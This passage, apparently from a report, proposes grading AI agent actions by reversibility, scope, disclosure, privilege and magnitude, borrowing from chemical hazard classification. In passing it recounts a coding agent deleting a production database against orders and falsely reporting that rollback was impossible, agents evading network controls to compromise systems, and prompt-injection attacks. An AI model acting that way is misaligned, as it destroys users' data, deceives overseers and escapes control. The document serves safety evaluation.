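Some researchers sort by cause. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category for tool misuse, which includes sending an email to the wrong recipient because the agent misunderstood or made something up. But it puts harms such as permission escalation under their root cause, so the same change in access rights can fall into different categories depending on whether an attack or a mistake caused it. This suits a survey of what benchmarks test, but it would not suit a warning label,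 which would have to change if an attacker was involved.

### What existing taxonomies classify

Several of the best-known lists classify something other than actions. In the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, "hazard" means the subject matter of a chatbot's unsafe answers, such as violent crimes or hate. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them by both domain and cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment).

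OWASP, a nonprofit community for software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) based the entries on incidents such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The list includes "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Cascading Failures" (Giskard, 2025). These are, respectively, a source, a failure and a way for failures to spread. A single entry can also combine several dimensions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes tool misuse as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, which is one failure with three possible sources. This approach is reasonable for a checklist that helps security teams decide what to fix first, but it does not sort individual actions into separate categories.

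Cisco's taxonomy sorts mainly by whether something outside the agent caused it to go wrong. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which introduces the second version, merges prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) into one objective, Goal Hijacking. Researchers had struggled to assign the hardest cases to one or the other. A new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, covers agents that go wrong without any identifiable outside instruction.

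| Taxonomy | What it sorts | What the labels describe | Example label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Vulnerabilities of agent applications | Sources and failures, mixed | Agent Goal Hijack |
| MLCommons AILuminate | A chatbot's answers | Subject matter linked to a kind of harm | Violent crimes |
| Cisco, version 2 | Attacks and agent behaviour | Source first, then failure | Goal Drift |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks described in publications | Cause and domain, separately | Privacy and security |
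| Wang and colleagues | Incidents | Breakdowns between a person and an agent | Boundary violation |
| *AgentDoG* | Whole records of an agent's work | Source, failure and harm, separately | Improper Tool Use |
| NIST, functional sample | Tools | What a tool enables a model to do | Running code |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Tool calls | How far someone can undo the effect | R1, exactly restorable |

Most of these labels leave out what operation the agent performed and whether it can be undone. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a code freeze, despite orders to change nothing. Cisco classifies this as Excessive Agency, because the agent exceeded its authority without an attacker. AgentDoG's scheme would probably label it an internal failure of the agent, an unconfirmed action and a harm to system integrity.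 Neither set of labels records that the agent deleted a live database, or whether anyone could restore it. Whether the database could be restored was in dispute at the time, because the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

Cisco does separate effect from failure in one useful rule. If someone verifies that a rollback has fully restored the intended state, the outcome label may be removed, but the record of the authorization violation stays. A shared taxonomy of effects could be kept likewise separate, adding to Cisco's categories without replacing them. NIST's functional sample and Waghmare and Sufi's grades come closest to such a taxonomy. But NIST's "running code" describes a capability that could have almost any effect, and Waghmare and Sufi's grade for undoing an action does not distinguish a bank transfer from an email.

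### Tool, call, sequence or incident

A taxonomy of effects still needs a unit to classify, and the tool is the easiest because someone can classify it once, before anyone uses it. Stein's study worked this way, which is how one researcher could cover 177,436 tools. The method works well for a tool that only sends a payment, but badly for general-purpose tools, such as a browser or a coding agent's shell. In Stein's data, these were 14.3% of all tools, but the servers that offered them had 45.4% of downloads. Labels on tools would therefore be least informative for some of the most popular ones.

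Waghmare and Sufi classify a call together with its arguments, assuming that it succeeds as requested. They give each tool a starting class based on its broadest effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, such as a preview that leaves the file unchanged. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise gets the most severe class. Considering the arguments makes classification more precise, but it takes more work and is easy to get wrong. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. During their review, an AI assistant recommended the mildest class for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

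AgentDoG classifies whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of an agent's actions and their results. An agent can take an unsafe step and still give a harmless-looking final answer, so a monitor that reads only the answer will miss the step. A sequence can also be dangerous even when each call is harmless on its own, as when an agent searches a mailbox and then emails out what it found. Anthropic could not reliably link its API customers' requests into sessions, so it scored individual calls and lost this view of the whole sequence.

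The unit also affects the statistics. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the calls in its sample appeared irreversible, and warned that counting calls gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as coding. An agent that edits a file 124 times and then emails a customer has made one irreversible call in 125, or 0.8%. If every session followed that pattern, every session would include an irreversible call.

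Incidents are the most informative unit to classify, but they are available last. From 3,754 records in two public databases, Wang and her colleagues selected 695 in which a deployed agent had failed a person who was using or encountering it. They derived 12 failure modes from these records. In a boundary violation, for example, the agent acts beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Incident reports can include the harm, which is not available to any classifier beforehand. But they rarely give consistent details on matters such as approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions, so the researchers could code an agent's autonomy only as low or high.

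The best base unit seems to be a call with its arguments and the state of its target. It is the smallest unit with a definite effect, and a client can still refuse it. The other units can build on it. A tool's label would be the most severe class that any of its calls can reach, a sequence would be a list of classified calls, and an incident report would list the calls involved along with the source, failure and harm. Calls that run scripts are harder to classify, because the classifier may not have access to the script's contents. Giving all such calls the most severe class would be safe, but it would probably bring back the constant prompts that users have learned to ignore.

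### Tools that change and agents that choose

The overnight software update that changes what a tool does is a problem for any of these units. Attaching the classification to a version of the tool solves part of it. A paint company that changes its formula has a new mixture to classify, and nobody considers this a flaw in the GHS. Similarly, if an update makes `delete_file` skip the recycle bin, the tool moves to a different class, but the classes themselves don't change. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already advises organisations with mature agent systems to keep one registry of tool definitions, versions and owners, and to require that tools be registered before they are used in production.

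Versions help less when a tool runs on someone else's server, because the operator can change its behaviour without changing its name or description. How often this happens is unclear. Stein collected each server's tools only once, so couldn't track changes. A client could treat any tool whose version it can't confirm as unclassified, and therefore as severe, but that would penalise careful operators too.

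Unlike ethanol, an agent chooses its actions. This is a deeper objection, but it matters less for hazard than it first appears to, because the agent's choice affects whether a deletion happens, not what the deletion does. A file with no other copy is lost whether the agent was careless, obeyed a hidden instruction or did exactly what the user wanted. Stein similarly distinguishes the underlying model, which determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, from the available tools, which determine whether that tendency can do damage. In the UN formula, the agent's judgment belongs under exposure.

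Limiting exposure may be less reliable with agents than with chemicals. Moving ethanol away from a flame reduces the risk of fire, but an agent blocked from making one hazardous call may find another with the same effect. Cisco describes a case that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents running with reduced safeguards coordinated through an unauthorized message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exposure can also rise in many places at once, because many agents run on the same model and a flaw in it affects all of them. Hazard labels can't show which agents are likely to work around controls, so evaluators would still have to test the agents.

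A taxonomy of actions also cannot cover harm from inaction. If an agent fails to send a reminder and the user misses a deadline, there is no action to classify. AgentDoG includes this kind of harm in its category of functional and opportunity harm, and incident databases can record it.

Agent actions are easier to deal with than chemicals in one respect, because a company can reduce the hazard of the action itself. The flash point of pure ethanol is fixed, so a manufacturer who wants a safer solvent has to find a different substance. But a storage company can make deletion recoverable by keeping old versions for 30 days, and an email provider can hold outgoing messages for a minute so that users can cancel them. A taxonomy based on effects would let either company claim a milder class for its tool.

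## Grading the severity of an action

A storage company that keeps deleted files for 30 days may want a milder hazard class for its deletion tool, and outsiders need a way to check whether that class is justified. Agent actions have no equivalent of a chemical's flash point, so researchers have proposed grading several other properties.

### What a usable criterion needs

Two people can check a criterion only if it includes an observable test. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* counts an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. A developer can check this by deleting a file and looking for a way to restore it.

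The 1-to-10 risk scores in Anthropic's study of tool calls have no such test. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the ten levels and relied on Claude's general judgment, so that the scores could reflect considerations nobody had anticipated. The company says the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for interpreting individually. This is a sensible way to survey a million calls, but another vendor using a different model could not check whether a call deserved a 4.

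The categories also need an order, which is easy to set when a scale measures one property. For example, a liquid that ignites at a lower temperature is more flammable. But if a scale measures both whether a change is permanent and who can see it, no measurement can settle whether a temporary change that outsiders can see is more severe than a permanent change that only the user can see.

Finally, a criterion needs a default for missing data. The US National Vulnerability Database rates flaws in software, and software makers sometimes announce a flaw but withhold the details. The database's staff then assume the worst for each missing value. This gives the software maker a reason to publish the details, because doing so can only lower the score.

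### The five Reversibility Classes

The most developed scale for a single property is the set of Reversibility Classes that Waghmare and Sufi published in November 2026.

| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The user can restore the exact prior state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
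| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without authorization |

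Compensation comes from database engineering, where if a long transaction fails halfway, further steps make up for the completed ones. *Revisable by Design* (2026) had already applied it to agents, sorting their actions into four classes: no effect, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi add a class for actions that are hard to recover from and state that disclosure is irreversible.

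An action must meet three conditions to count as exactly restorable, or R1:

1. A version history or a copy made before the call holds the full prior state.
2. The user or account the agent acts for can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a private file with version history meets all three. An audit log that lists old permission settings may meet only the first, because the person reading the log may not have the authority to restore those settings.

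R1 and R2 actions can both be undone, but undoing an R2 action leaves something behind. In SQLite, a widely used database program, a user can undo the creation of a table by dropping it. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite keeps an empty internal table afterwards. Most users would accept this leftover table, so creating a table is R2.

When a call has several effects, the worst one determines the call's class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, so rescheduling a meeting is not R4 merely because the attendees get an automatic email. They acknowledge that the boundary between disclosure and notification needs clearer guidance.

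The classifier goes through an ordered list of rules that lower a tool's starting class for particular arguments, and applies the first that fits. Each rule must describe a specific safe form of the call, so the absence of an obviously dangerous keyword isn't enough. A call with a missing argument normally keeps its starting class, and unrecognised calls go to R4.

A company can also lower a class for its own systems if it documents the reason, though never for a disclosure. For example, it could claim R1 for edits to private files by saving a copy before each edit. The software must confirm that the copy exists before allowing the call. If the copy fails, the call reverts to its original class.

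*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also grades calls together with their arguments and names its grades R0, R1, R2 and so on. But its grades combine reversibility with how far the effects spread. It grades an email to an outside recipient R2, while Waghmare and Sufi's criteria make the same email R4. Two companies could exchange logs with "R2" entries and not notice that they were using the label differently.

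### What the tests of the classes found

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to apply the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, the most severe class. These are draft labels based on each tool's broadest effect, so they do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

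They then compared the labels with the hints that MCP servers attach to their tools. These hints can indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether it can be destructive and whether it is open-world, meaning that it reaches outside systems. They classed read-only tools as R0 and all other open-world tools as R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they were not. The class based on hints differed from the registry label for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. It was more severe for 85 of these and milder for 33.

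Some differences were unavoidable, because no combination of hints produces R2. Others look more serious, such as the ten tools with read-only hints that the registry puts in R4. Neither set of labels has been verified, so someone would have to examine those tools to find out whether the server or the registry is wrong. The choice of labels also affects users, because 61 tools would need approval under one set but not the other.

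The only human check so far is weak. Sufi, who coauthored the classes, reviewed 150 tools and classified 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings (51%) matched the registry. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The match rate therefore doesn't measure agreement between people or the registry's accuracy. An independent test would need several people to rate the tools without seeing any suggestions or each other's answers.

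It seems fairly easy to recognise actions that do nothing or can never be undone, and much harder to grade those in between. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 tools that the registry puts in R0 or R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, he confirmed one and moved the rest to more severe classes. The ratings differed over whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three conditions for R1. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which pulled the overall match rate down. If each class counted in proportion to its size in the registry, the rate would be about 74%.

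Waghmare and Sufi also went through 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a client using the classes would have stopped to ask the user. The runs came from two public benchmarks, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, the data the agent read contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

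| Rule for when to ask | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session rule | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read data, the session rule assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the company has approved the destination. All 11 of the additional actions it stopped depended on treating a web request as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, the classes stopped no more harmful actions than a rule that asks before every write, and they avoided almost no prompts. An action has to be in R1 to avoid a prompt that the simpler rule would show, and few of the recorded calls qualified. Saving copies first barely helped, because only 15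 of the 59 recorded file additions met the conditions, and only one of those was in a harmless run. Nobody ran the agents again, so the replay can't show what the agents or users would have done after a prompt.

The most useful experiments tested whether recovery works. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 situations, each with two sets of data. The standard undo restored an ordinary Git commit exactly, but it failed to restore the pending merge. When a colleague had made a later commit, it removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, dropping a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added since. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed.

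Other actions were easier to undo than their label suggested. The registry puts SQLite's `write_query` in R4 because the tool saves each change immediately, so a later rollback does nothing. But the researchers could restore the old values when they had recorded them beforehand, and a check kept the restore from overwriting any row edited in the meantime.

Whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the type of editor. In the tested versions, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts written in a rich-text editor.

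These results suggest that an R1 label should state its conditions, such as "no merge pending and no later commits". *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can use such conditions. A person lists which tool undoes which, and can specify that an entry counts only if a condition holds at the time of the call. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses calls that score below 0.80. In simulated customer service, the system raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry, and often lowered the score of stronger models. The task score doesn't directly measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

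### Scope, disclosure, privilege and magnitude

Reversibility leaves out much of what makes an action serious. Waghmare and Sufi themselves say that it does not replace an assessment of severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Other work supplies four more candidate axes.

Scope of effect describes whom an action reaches. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* distinguishes effects that stay within the user's own objects from those that reach another party, an outside address or shared state. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels for add-on skills that extend what an agent can do: the user alone, a team, everyone on a platform, and outside systems or third parties. Both scales measure who is affected more than how many, so a message to one outsider would rank above a change that disrupts a team of 50.

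*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, separates scale from system dependency, which are often combined under "scope". Scale is the number of people, files or services the action touches directly. System dependency is how much else relies on them. An edit to a company-wide email template touches one file, but many teams depend on it. A client can often count recipients, but it may be unable to find out who depends on a template.

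CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities, dropped its "scope" metric in version 4.0. The new version rates the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other affected systems, according to *CVSS V4.0*, an article from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. An agent taxonomy could likewise grade an action's effect on the user separately from its effect on others.

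Disclosure should have its own axis because it is permanent but varies widely in importance. Waghmare and Sufi put all intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, so an emailed lunch menu and an emailed password get the same class. Hossain and colleagues grade data as public, internal, confidential or restricted, with health records and private keys in the last group. These levels are harder to check than the number of recipients, because a document's sensitivity depends on what it means to its owner. Still, a program can recognise many passwords and keys by their format, and a company may already label its confidential files.

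*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* defines an expansion of privilege as an action that grants another party standing access or otherwise expands capability. The immediate effect can be tiny and easy to reverse, since a user can withdraw access to a document with a click. The danger comes from what the other party does while they have access. To account for this, Waghmare and Sufi generally put access changes in R3, and they concede that R3 therefore combines two different things. A separate axis for privilege would let R3 mean only that recovery is hard.

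Magnitude is the size of the direct effect. Shang and colleagues call it harm intensity and illustrate it by comparing a $500 transfer with a $500,000 one. They distinguish it from scale and reversibility. Sending the same leaked passwords to a thousand people rather than one changes the scale but not the intensity. Permanently deleting unimportant temporary files is irreversible but does little harm.

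The amount of a transfer is easy to read from the call, but cutoffs are much harder to choose, because $500 is a month's food for one user and negligible for another. A taxonomy could use fixed cutoffs anyway, as the GHS does for acute toxicity, or it could record the amount and let each company set its own limits. Recording the amount fits better with a taxonomy that describes actions without prescribing how to respond.

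Shang and colleagues tested whether models respond to these differences. They took 157 recorded agent runs, changed one property at a time, stopped each run at a critical moment and asked 20 models what they would do next. The properties they changed also included how vulnerable the affected person or data was, and oversight, meaning whether anyone could review the action before it took effect. When there was no safe way to fulfil the request, the average rate of unsafe actions was highest after changes to oversight, at 60%, compared with 57% after changes to scale and 38% after changes to harm intensity.

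| Property changed | Cases that were safe in the original run | Cases that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 86 | 45 (52.3%) |
| Scale | 78 | 14 (17.9%) |

Models may therefore be better at noticing harmful content in a message than noticing that it goes to too many people. If so, a label stating the number of recipients would be most useful where the model's own judgment is weakest. The comparison is rough, because not every change suited every run and AI judges decided which actions were unsafe. The judges agreed with human labels on safety in 66 of 84 checked cases.

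A hazard grade should exclude oversight, even though oversight has a large effect. A confirmation prompt makes a harmful transfer less likely but does not change the transfer itself, so it corresponds to exposure in the UN formula. If a prompt lowered the hazard grade, a client might remove the prompt because the grade was low.

### Two schemes from financial services

Banks already sort actions by consequence, and two proposals from 2026 extend this practice to AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action as part of a standard description of what a deployed agent may do. Several authors work with MLCommons, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator.

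| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Memos, code, emails | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Set priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
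| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
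| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant them credentials | Amplifying |

Separating A8 from A9 is valuable. A trade that the bank can still cancel and a completed wire transfer both involve money, but only the trade leaves time to correct a mistake. Anyone can also check whether a transaction can still be cancelled.

The list is less convincing as a severity scale. A7 is "hard to reverse" but comes before A8, which is "partially reversible", and "amplifying" is not a degree of reversibility. Hsu and colleagues say that the order also reflects consequence, but they give no rule for combining it with reversibility. None of the twelve classes mentions deletion. The closest is probably A5, which would label the loss of a file's only copy "reversible". Most of the classes are kinds of action, just as chemical hazard classes are kinds of hazard, and each would need its own severity categories.

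The classification also has six modifiers, including the sensitivity of the data an agent may access and the range of people affected. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier, and the modifiers record this without changing its class.

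*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) assigns points to each of an agent's tools based on what the tool does. A tool that reads internal data gets 0.5 points, one that reads from an outside service gets 1, one that makes reversible changes gets 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes gets 5. The agent's tool score is the sum of these points, with a maximum of 20. The final score gives 60% of the weight to the product of the agent's potential impact (1 to 10) and its autonomy (1 to 5), and 40% to the tool score.

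The cap keeps a large number of low-risk tools from adding up to a high score. One simulated agent has 60 tools that only read internal data, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its tools add up to 30 points, and a plain sum would give it 32, close to the scores of the most dangerous agents. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2, in the lowest of three tiers.

But the cap doesn't solve the problem within the tool score. An agent with forty read-only tools reaches the maximum of 20, and so does an agent with four tools that can each wire money. Only the impact score, which a business manager assigns and a risk officer countersigns, can distinguish the two agents. The points also imply that two reversible tools are as serious as one irreversible tool, and no measurement supports that ratio.

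### The six running examples, graded

The table applies the Reversibility Classes and the other four axes to the running examples, assuming that each call succeeds as requested.

| Action | Reversibility | Who is affected | Disclosure to outsiders | New privilege | Magnitude readable from the call or its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a mailbox | R0 | The user | None | None | Number of messages found |
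| Editing a private file with version history | R1 | The user | None | None | Amount of text changed |
| Deleting a file without version history | R4 | The user | None | None | Number and size of files |
| Emailing an outside address | R4 | The user and an outsider | A copy of the text | None | Number of recipients and attachments |
| Sending a bank transfer | R4, or R3 if the bank has a recall process | The user and an outsider | Payment details | None | Amount of money |
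| Giving an outside account access to a document | R4 | The user and an outsider | The document itself | Standing access | Number of documents, and whether access includes editing |

Four of the six actions can end up in R4, so reversibility alone would barely help a client distinguish them. The other columns separate them because the deletion affects only the user, the email discloses information, the transfer has an amount, and the sharing change creates a privilege.

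Two of these classes are debatable. The transfer fits R3 if the bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, because recovery then needs an outside process. The example includes no such process, so the cautious default applies. The sharing change is not R3 because it does more than alter a setting: it is meant to let an outsider read the document, and nobody can make the outsider forget what they read.

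An action can also rate high on one axis and low on another. A $5 transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, but few users would care. A public post containing a client's medical details takes seconds to delete, but the harm may be grave if hundreds of people have already read it.

Graders can even disagree about whether the post is reversible. Under the test in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, someone could argue that it is, because the website has a way to remove it. Shang and colleagues say that it isn't, because the information has already spread. Their answer is better, since the harm comes from what readers now know. A shared criterion should state that restoring the page does not count as reversing the action.

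### For and against a single severity number

The main argument for a single number is that a client eventually has to allow the call, ask the user or refuse. A user who sees a prompt in the middle of a task won't weigh five grades, and a security team with 10,000 logged actions needs to know which to read first. If the taxonomy doesn't provide a number, each vendor will probably invent one, and ratings will again be inconsistent between vendors.

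Software security shows that a common severity score can work. CVSS rates a vulnerability on many metrics and calculates a score from 0 to 10. According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), version 4.0 converts the metrics to a six-digit code, looks up the score for that code in a table of 270 entries, and lowers the score if the vulnerability is milder than the worst case with the same code. Anyone with the metric values can recalculate the score or ignore it.

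Hossain and colleagues use a simpler formula for agent skills. They grade five properties from 0 to 3: how easily text can hijack the skill's instructions (*H*), the sensitivity of its data (*D*), the irreversibility of its actions (*I*), how far harm spreads (*S*) and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (*C*). The score is

(2*H* + 1.5*D* + 1.5*I* + 2*S* + 2*C*) / 2.7

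and it runs from 0 to 10. They say the ranking hardly depends on the weights. For example, the average profile of one kind of malicious skill scores 6.65 with these weights and 6.59 with equal ones.

That stability may not carry over to ordinary actions. Hossain and colleagues say it arises because the five properties tend to rise together in malicious skills, but the properties do not rise together in the running examples. A tool that permanently deletes the user's own everyday documents might get 1 for hijacking, 1 for sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for the other two. The low grades would offset the high grade for irreversibility, giving a score of 3.0, which is "Low" on the scale, even though the user could lose the only copy of a file.

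A single number also makes mistakes in the underlying grades harder to see. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a skill that searches a mailbox and deletes matching messages. It scores 7.2, or "High", partly because their scale treats every deletion as irreversible. If the email provider kept deleted messages in a recoverable folder, the irreversibility grade should fall from 3 to 1, which would lower the score to 6.1, or "Medium". A user who saw only "High" could not tell that the rating depended on whether deleted messages could be recovered.

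Using the worst grade instead of an average avoids the cancelling, but it would put a $5 transfer and a $500,000 one at the same level if both are irreversible. A fixed order of importance also gives odd results. The seven-level scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* ranks any attacker-driven effect on another party above any irreversible loss that affects only the user. An unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider would therefore rank above the destruction of the user's only copy of a thesis.

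Hossain and colleagues publish their score beside a CVSS score and a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. They argue that merging the three into one number would hide cases in which they disagree. Kang and colleagues warn that their reversibility score does not measure overall safety or whether the user authorized the action.

It is better to standardize the separate grades and let the people who use them calculate any total. In chemical classification, the GHS gives a substance that is both flammable and toxic a category for each hazard and does not add them together. With separate grades for AI actions, a bank could calculate a total that gives most weight to the amount of money, while a hospital could give most weight to disclosure. If either publishes its formula along with the grades, an outsider can tell whether two different scores reflect different actions or only different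 priorities.

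## Mixtures of chemicals and combinations of tools

A hazard grade describes one action, but agents combine actions. An agent with read-only tools for searching a mailbox and fetching web pages can still use them together to pass the user's mail to a stranger. Chemical suppliers have a similar problem with products made from several substances, such as paints and cleaners, and the GHS has rules for grading the whole product.

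### How the GHS classifies a mixture

The United Nations text defines a mixture as two or more substances that do not react with each other. To classify one for acute toxicity, a supplier tries three methods in order and uses the first for which it has enough data:

1. Test results for the mixture itself.
2. Bridging, which carries over the category of a similar mixture that someone has tested.
3. Calculation from the toxicity of the ingredients.

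Under bridging, for example, if a supplier dilutes a tested mixture with something no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient, the diluted product may keep the original category. A new batch of a tested mixture from the same manufacturer also keeps its category, unless there is reason to think the toxicity has changed. If two tested mixtures with the same ingredients are in the same category, an untested mixture of those ingredients at concentrations between theirs belongs in that category too.

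The calculation uses the additivity formula:

100/ATEmix = sum of (Cᵢ/ATEᵢ)

Cᵢ is the concentration of ingredient *i* in percent, and ATEᵢ is its acute toxicity estimate, which is the LD50 if one is available. ATEmix is the estimate for the whole mixture. The sum normally includes every toxic ingredient that makes up at least 1% of the mixture and leaves out harmless ones such as water and sugar.

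Suppose a liquid contains 10% of an ingredient with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg, 20% of one with an LD50 of 500 mg/kg, and 70% water. The sum is 10/100 + 20/500 = 0.14, so ATEmix is 100/0.14, or about 714 mg/kg. That puts the liquid in Category 4, which covers 300 to 2,000 mg/kg.

The formula adds up fractions of a lethal dose. For each kilogram of body weight, 714 mg of the liquid contains about 71 mg of the stronger poison, or 71% of its LD50, and 143 mg of the weaker one, or 29% of its LD50. The two fractions add up to one full LD50.

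If a supplier knows only an ingredient's category, the GHS provides a deliberately cautious value for the formula, 100 mg/kg for Category 3 and 500 mg/kg for Category 4. The example already uses these values, so its estimate would still be 714 mg/kg. But if the Category 3 ingredient had a measured LD50 of 257 mg/kg, using that value instead of 100 would raise the mixture's estimate to about 1,267 mg/kg. This is another reason to record the measurement as well as the grade.

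If an ingredient that makes up 1% or more of the mixture has no usable data, the supplier classifies the mixture by its other ingredients and states what percentage has unknown toxicity. Reliable data on whole mixtures rarely exist for cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction, so suppliers generally classify a mixture for one of these hazards once an ingredient with that hazard passes a set concentration.

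Additivity assumes that the ingredients don't change each other's effects. Suppliers must therefore consider available evidence that one ingredient strengthens another's effects. They may use evidence that one weakens another's effects to lower the hazard category, but only if the data are sufficient. If the ingredients react to form a new product during manufacture, the supplier must classify that product from scratch.

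### The dispute over gas mixtures

The gas industry objected to the formula within months of the GHS's adoption. Gas companies make thousands of mixtures to order, some with up to 20 gases, so they can't test each one and need a formula. But *Classification of gas mixtures for toxic effects* (2003), a submission from the European Industrial Gases Association, argued that the GHS formula substantially understated the danger.

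Its main example was carbon monoxide. The toxicity of gases is usually measured by the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of the test animals. Carbon monoxide has an LC50 of 1,880 parts per million (ppm) over four hours. At the time, Category 4 for gases ended at an LC50 of 5,000 ppm, so a blend of carbon monoxide and a harmless gas reached Category 4 only if it was at least 37.6% carbon monoxide (1,880/5,000). EU law classified such a blend as harmful from 0.5%. EIGA pointed out that a 37.6% blend has 250 times the carbon monoxide concentration considered immediately dangerous to life. It proposed replacing the formula for gases with fixed concentration limits, which would put carbon monoxide blends in Category 4 from 0.5% and Category 3 from 5%.

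Experts on the UN sub-committee that maintains the GHS generally accepted that there might be a problem, especially in workplaces. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Sixth Session* (2003) records that some of them also thought the comparison misleading, because workplace exposure limits are based on risk rather than hazard and often concern harms other than acute poisoning. In July 2004 the sub-committee referred the question to the OECD. The mandate, in the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Seventh Session* (2004), included testing whether the formula suited gases and whether the problem came from hazard or exposure, but excluded the relationship between the criteria and workplace exposure limits.

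In October 2006, a smaller working group that included EIGA and four governments proposed a solution. Its paper, the United Nations' *Toxic gas mixtures* (2006), reports that some mixtures the GHS left unclassified had poisoned and even killed people. North American and European rules already treated those mixtures as hazardous, so the GHS had lowered protection, which its own ground rules forbade. The group kept the formula and raised the upper limit of Category 4 for gases from 5,000 to 20,000 ppm. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Twelfth Session* (2006) records that the sub-committee adopted the change that December, almost four years after EIGA's first paper.

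| Gas, blended with a harmless one | Original GHS | Revised GHS | EU rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphine | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Chlorine | 2.93% | 0.73% | 0.5% |
| Carbon monoxide | 37.6% | 9.4% | 0.5% |

The table shows the lowest concentration at which each set of rules classified a mixture as at least harmful. The revision brought the threshold for chlorine close to the EU's but left the one for carbon monoxide far above it. A cylinder that is half carbon monoxide is still only in Category 4. One member of the working group also wanted to raise the limit of Category 3, which would have given more mixtures a stronger warning, but the others disagreed.

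The dangerous blends in these examples fell outside the categories because the scale ended at too low an LC50. The formula was probably not at fault, since it only adjusts for dilution when one toxic gas is mixed with a harmless one. Extending the scale also changed the classification of pure gases such as silane, which has an LC50 of 9,500 ppm and moved from outside the four categories into Category 4.

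### Why tools do not add up

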